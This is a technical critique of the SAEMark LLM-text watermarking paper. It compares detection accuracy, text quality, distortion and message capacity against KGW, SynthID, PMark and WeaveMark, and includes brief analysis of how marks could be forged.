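A forger may not need a key. Someone could insert a "not" into one sentence of a marked text. If that sentence's score barely changes, the detector will still attribute the text to the original user, who never received the altered statement. Making the mark more robust to editing makes this kind of forgery easier.

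## How detection and text quality compare with KGW and SynthID

Yu and colleagues compared SAEMark with eight zero-bit watermarks, including KGW and SynthID, and in the August version with Waterfall as well. They generated the texts with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: 500 continuations of English web pages from C4, 500 summaries of Chinese texts from LCSTS, 257 solutions to Python exercises from MBPP, and answers to 169 instructions from PandaLM. They ran the zero-bit watermarks with MarkLLM, an open-source toolkit, and compared all detectors at a false positive rate of 1%. Each detector only had to classify texts as marked or unmarked.

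Two of the other rivals matter for what follows. SWEET is a variant of KGW for program code, which marks only the positions where the model has a real choice of tokens. EXP uses the key and the preceding tokens to give every candidate token a random number r between 0 and 1, and picks the token with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. These are the F1 scores in percent, which are the same in the preprint and the August version:

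| | SAEMark | KGW | SynthID | Best other zero-bit rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.7 | 99.2 | 98.2 | 99.6 (SWEET) |
| Chinese | 99.2 | 99.1 | 97.6 | 99.3 (EXP) |
| Python | 66.3 | 48.0 | 41.0 | 62.4 (SWEET) |
| Instructions | 84.6 | 88.8 | 77.0 | 86.2 (SWEET) |

SAEMark and KGW detect marked English text almost equally well. Of 500 marked texts, SAEMark missed one, KGW missed two and SynthID missed 14. Most of the half-point gap in accuracy between SAEMark and KGW comes from false alarms. The published accuracies imply that SAEMark flagged two of 500 unmarked texts and KGW flagged six, both close to the five that a 1% false-alarm rate allows.

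In Yu and colleagues' own results, EXP is slightly more accurate than SAEMark on Chinese, and KGW and SWEET are more accurate on instructions. This contradicts their statement in the August version that SAEMark is more accurate than its rivals "across all domains".

SynthID does better in other papers' tests. *PMARK* (Huo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) detected both KGW and SynthID in at least 99.8% of unedited English texts at the same false positive rate. *WEAVEMARK* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found 99.3% for SynthID and 99.1% for KGW at 200 tokens, and 98.1% against 93.0% at 50 tokens. An instruction-tuned model like Qwen, especially at a low temperature, often puts nearly all its probability on one next token, which leaves SynthID's tournament little to choose from. KGW can make up for some of this with a larger bonus. Yu and colleagues don't report the bonus they used for KGW, or any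 other settings for the rival methods, so it is hard to know how much of SynthID's deficit comes from the method itself.

SWEET detected 99.6% of marked English texts but none of the Chinese ones, which looks like a technical fault. Nothing in SWEET's method is specific to English, and KGW, which works in almost the same way, detected 98.8% of the Chinese texts. A badly chosen threshold for when the model has a real choice of next token could cause this failure. Yu and colleagues instead treat the result as evidence that existing watermarks don't carry over between languages.

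### Programs and instructions

SAEMark's clearest lead over KGW and SynthID is on Python code, though it still misses half the marked programs. It detected 129 of 257, against 118 for SWEET, 82 for KGW and 67 for SynthID. Chance could explain its lead over SWEET, but not its lead over KGW.

Yu and colleagues credit the SAE features, which they say capture meaning independent of language. A simpler explanation is that SAEMark generates far more text. KGW writes each program once, while SAEMark tries up to 50 versions of every block and may restart 14 times. KGW could gain a similar advantage by generating 50 marked programs and keeping the one with the most green tokens. Without a comparison at equal compute, the result doesn't show that SAE features suit code better than green lists do.

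Short programs may account for many of SAEMark's misses. The detector looks for a correlation between scores and targets, and with few blocks even a strong correlation can arise by chance. At the usual significance level, a program with four blocks needs a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.63 for a text of ten sentences. When code is predictable, the candidate blocks also resemble one another, which leaves fewer distinct scores to choose from.

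MBPP comes with tests that check whether a program works, but Yu and colleagues report only detection results on it. This is a serious omission for a code watermark, because SAEMark picks each block by its score without running the code, and one wrong line can break an otherwise correct program.

KGW detected more marked answers to instructions than SAEMark did, 80.4% against 73.9%. These and all the other percentages in that part of the results are consistent with a test of 138 answers but not 169. Yu and colleagues don't explain the missing 31. They acknowledge elsewhere that some answers are too short to carry a mark, and they may have dropped those. With 138 answers, KGW's lead is nine texts, which could be due to chance.

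### Judging the quality of marked text

Yu and colleagues measured quality by having GPT-4o compare marked answers to the PandaLM instructions with unmarked ones. SAEMark scored 67.6%, KGW 41.5% and SynthID 36.0%. In the preprint, they define the score as the share of marked answers that GPT-4o did not judge worse than the unmarked ones. In the August version they call it a "win-rate", which normally means the share judged better.

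The preprint's definition fits the numbers better. If a watermark had no effect on quality, the marked and unmarked answers would be two samples from the same model, and each would lose equally often. At least half of the marked answers would then be "not worse", and more if there were ties. A harmless watermark would score 67.6% if about 35% of the comparisons were ties. If 67.6% were a win rate, SAEMark would improve the text in about two cases out of three, which is hard to believe because the method aims at random targets.

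The competing schemes' scores are much more surprising, because their order is roughly the opposite of what one would expect if the watermarks caused the differences. EXP is designed to preserve the model's distribution by choosing each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it. Yet it has the lowest score, 23.2%, which means GPT-4o judged more than three quarters of its answers to be worse than unmarked text. SynthID and two other schemes built to preserve the distribution, DIP (36.5%) and Unbiased (40.2%), also score below KGW, which changes the distribution.

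Repetition could explain part of EXP's result, because the same context always leads to the same choice and the text can get stuck in a loop. But a difference in settings seems at least as likely. Yu and colleagues ran the rival methods from a toolkit and SAEMark from their own software. The two may have differed in temperature, answer length or how they presented the instruction to the model, and a judge would notice any of these. Yu and colleagues don't report comparing unmarked answers from the two, which would have checked for such differences, so the 26-point gap between SAEMark and KGW is weak evidence about the watermarks.

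The August version adds a better test. On BIGGen-Bench, a set of varied writing and reasoning tasks, a judge model gives each answer a grade from 1 to 5:

| | Qwen2.5 (7B) | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Gemma 3 (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 4.13 | 3.69 | 4.26 |
| KGW | 3.97 | 3.56 | 3.98 |
| Waterfall | 4.02 | 3.62 | 4.19 |
| SAEMark | 4.05 | 3.85 | 4.23 |

This comparison does not include SynthID. Of the three watermarks it covers, SAEMark has the best score with every model, but the gaps are much smaller than on PandaLM. With Qwen, the model used in both tests, SAEMark beats KGW by 0.08 points. With Llama, the marked answers score 0.16 higher than the unmarked ones, which suggests that chance or a difference in settings can shift a score by about that much. KGW's loss is more convincing because it appears with all three models and averages 0.19.

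Google DeepMind's 2024 paper in *Nature* reports a live trial of SynthID on responses from the company's chatbot Gemini. Yu and colleagues mention the trial in their appendix and say that feedback from real users in millions of interactions helped to validate the method. They do not discuss how this fits with their finding that GPT-4o judged 64% of SynthID's answers to be worse than unmarked text. A trial with real users is much closer to how people would encounter a watermark in practice, and SAEMark has not had one. In 2026 SynthID is still a standard point of comparison in watermark research, and it is among the strongest methods in Park and colleagues' detection tests.

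### Whether selection can harm the text

Yu and colleagues give a theoretical argument for the quality of SAEMark's text, which they summarize on the project page as "Selection, Not Modification". KGW can push the model into a word it would rarely choose, and the model then has to continue the sentence from that word. SAEMark only selects among whole sentences that the model wrote without interference, so Yu and colleagues conclude that the quality stays within the model's own capabilities.

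Choosing among the model's own drafts rules out damage such as a sentence the model could not have produced. It doesn't rule out repeatedly choosing the worse drafts unless the score is unrelated to quality, which Yu and colleagues don't test.

The number of drafts limits the harm. Suppose 1 draft in 1,000 contains a certain kind of mistake. The chance that at least one of 50 drafts contains it is 4.9%, so in a single attempt even a score that always favored the mistake could put it into at most about 5% of sentences, which is still about 50 times the original rate. If the score is unrelated to the mistake, the rate stays at 0.1%.

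Huo, Liu and colleagues' *PMARK* formally defines a distortion-free watermark as one that, averaged over all keys, leaves the model's probability for every possible next sentence unchanged. SemStamp, which accepts only sentences in valid regions of meaning, doesn't meet this definition unless the model's sentences are equally likely to fall in each region. Suppose 80% of the model's drafts fall in region A and 20% in region B, and each key makes only one region valid, with A and B equally likely. Half of all keys then require a sentence from B, so B's share rises from 20% to 50%.

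The theorem is about valid regions, but SAEMark's rule of taking the draft closest to a target has the same weakness. If 49 of 50 drafts score between 0.12 and 0.14 and the last one scores 0.19, SAEMark picks the last one whenever the target is above 0.165. If the targets follow the bell curve that Yu and colleagues measured for ordinary sentences, cut off at two standard deviations, this happens for 20% of keys, whereas a fair draw would pick that draft 2% of the time. The targets come from one fixed distribution, while the drafts' scores depend on the topic and the previous sentence, so the two will often not match.

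PMark, a method by Huo and colleagues, avoids the problem by comparing the drafts only with one another. It scores every draft, splits the drafts at the median score, and uses a random bit from the key to decide whether to keep the upper or the lower half. It then picks a draft at random from that half. With 50 drafts, for example, each has a 1/2 × 1/25 = 1/50 chance of being picked, the same as in a fair draw. PMark starts with 64 drafts and halves them four times, using a different score each time, which leaves four drafts to pick from.

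SAEMark could do something similar by letting the key choose a rank, such as the 37th highest of 50 scores. But a detector can't recover a sentence's rank from the finished text alone. PMark's detector has to generate new drafts for every sentence to estimate the median, which requires access to the model that wrote the text. A second version of PMark skips this step by assuming that the median is zero, but it loses the exact guarantee. SAEMark's fixed scale also keeps the detector simple, but it introduces some distortion.

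### One user, one key

A guarantee that holds on average over keys may not hold for a user who always has the same key. SynthID's guarantee is also an average, but its random bits depend on the last few tokens as well as the key. One user's texts contain thousands of different contexts, so the deviations largely cancel out. SAEMark's targets depend only on the key and the position of the sentence. If a user's first target is 0.19, every answer they receive will open with a high-scoring sentence, probably a fairly long one. Each of the other nine sentences will have its own fixed tendency. These tendencies won't average out over a larger sample, though a reader may never notice them.

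The repeated targets also make keeping the keys secret a weak defense against forgery. Each sentence's score in a marked text should be close to its target, and anyone can download the anchor model and its SAE. Someone with one text marked for a user could therefore compute the ten scores and use them as targets for a forged text. They would need the list of features to ignore, but they could approximate it by running the anchor model on ordinary text. A few more texts marked for the same user would make their estimates of the targets more accurate.

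The operator could instead derive each target from the key and the previous sentence. That would hide the pattern and let the deviations cancel out over many texts. It would also make the mark more fragile, because changing one sentence would give the detector the wrong target for the next.

### Carrying more bits

KGW and SynthID don't encode a user number, so SAEMark's capacity has to be compared with that of another multi-bit method. The only one Yu and colleagues tested is Waterfall, which has a language model paraphrase a text and uses a keyed reordering of the vocabulary to steer its word choice. In the main results, Waterfall's F1 is 93.2% on English and 11.6% on Python, but these scores measure only whether the detector finds a mark. In the August version's latency comparison, Waterfall's F1 is 98.1% and SAEMark's is 99.5%, a gap of 1.4 points, compared with 6.5 in the main results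 for English. Yu and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

The SAEMark paper also compares how many users each method can distinguish at a fixed text length. SAEMark was well ahead of Waterfall, with over 90% accuracy at 10 bits. Newer methods carry far more bits. From 200 tokens, about the length of ten SAEMark sentences of at most 20 tokens each, WeaveMark, by Park and colleagues, recovers a complete 32-bit message in 89.8% of texts. An earlier method, BiMark, does so in 20.8%.

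WeaveMark writes a message as follows:

1. Encode the message with an error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits. A 32-bit message becomes 64 bits.
2. At each token, use the preceding context to pick several of these bits and assign them to ten layers.
3. In each layer, split the vocabulary in two and make one half more likely and the other less likely. The bit and a random mask together decide which half gains.
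4. Draw the token from the resulting probabilities.

The mask makes each half gain and lose probability equally often, so the average probabilities stay the same. To read the message, the detector counts the votes for 0 and 1 at each of the 64 positions. It also uses the margins, since a vote of 100 to 0 is more reliable than one of 100 to 99.

The detector decodes the 64 bits in two blocks and compares each block with 65,536 valid patterns, or about 131,000 comparisons in all. SAEMark's detector would need to try 4.3 billion keys, one for every possible 32-bit message. The extra capacity is useful even to an operator with few users. If 1,024 users receive random 32-bit numbers, a random wrong message has about a 1 in 4 million chance of matching any of them.

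A decoder like this always returns a message, even for unmarked text, so an operator also needs a test for whether the text is marked. Park and colleagues reserve two of the ten layers for this test, which lowers the recovery rate for 32-bit messages to 71.2%. In their editing tests, WeaveMark still recovers 86.0% of 16-bit messages when 10% of words are replaced by synonyms, and 44.2% when 20% are replaced.

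Its summaries are close in quality to unmarked ones. On translations, the BLEU score, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, falls from 25.2 to 23.2. This is a noticeable drop for a method that preserves the average probabilities, though Park and colleagues call it slight.

Like KGW and SynthID, WeaveMark needs control over the token probabilities, so customers of a closed model can't use it. The published figures come from different conditions. Park and colleagues used Llama-3-8B on news text at a temperature of 1.0, while Yu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 0.7. A higher temperature gives a token watermark more choices, so WeaveMark would probably do worse in SAEMark's test than in its own.
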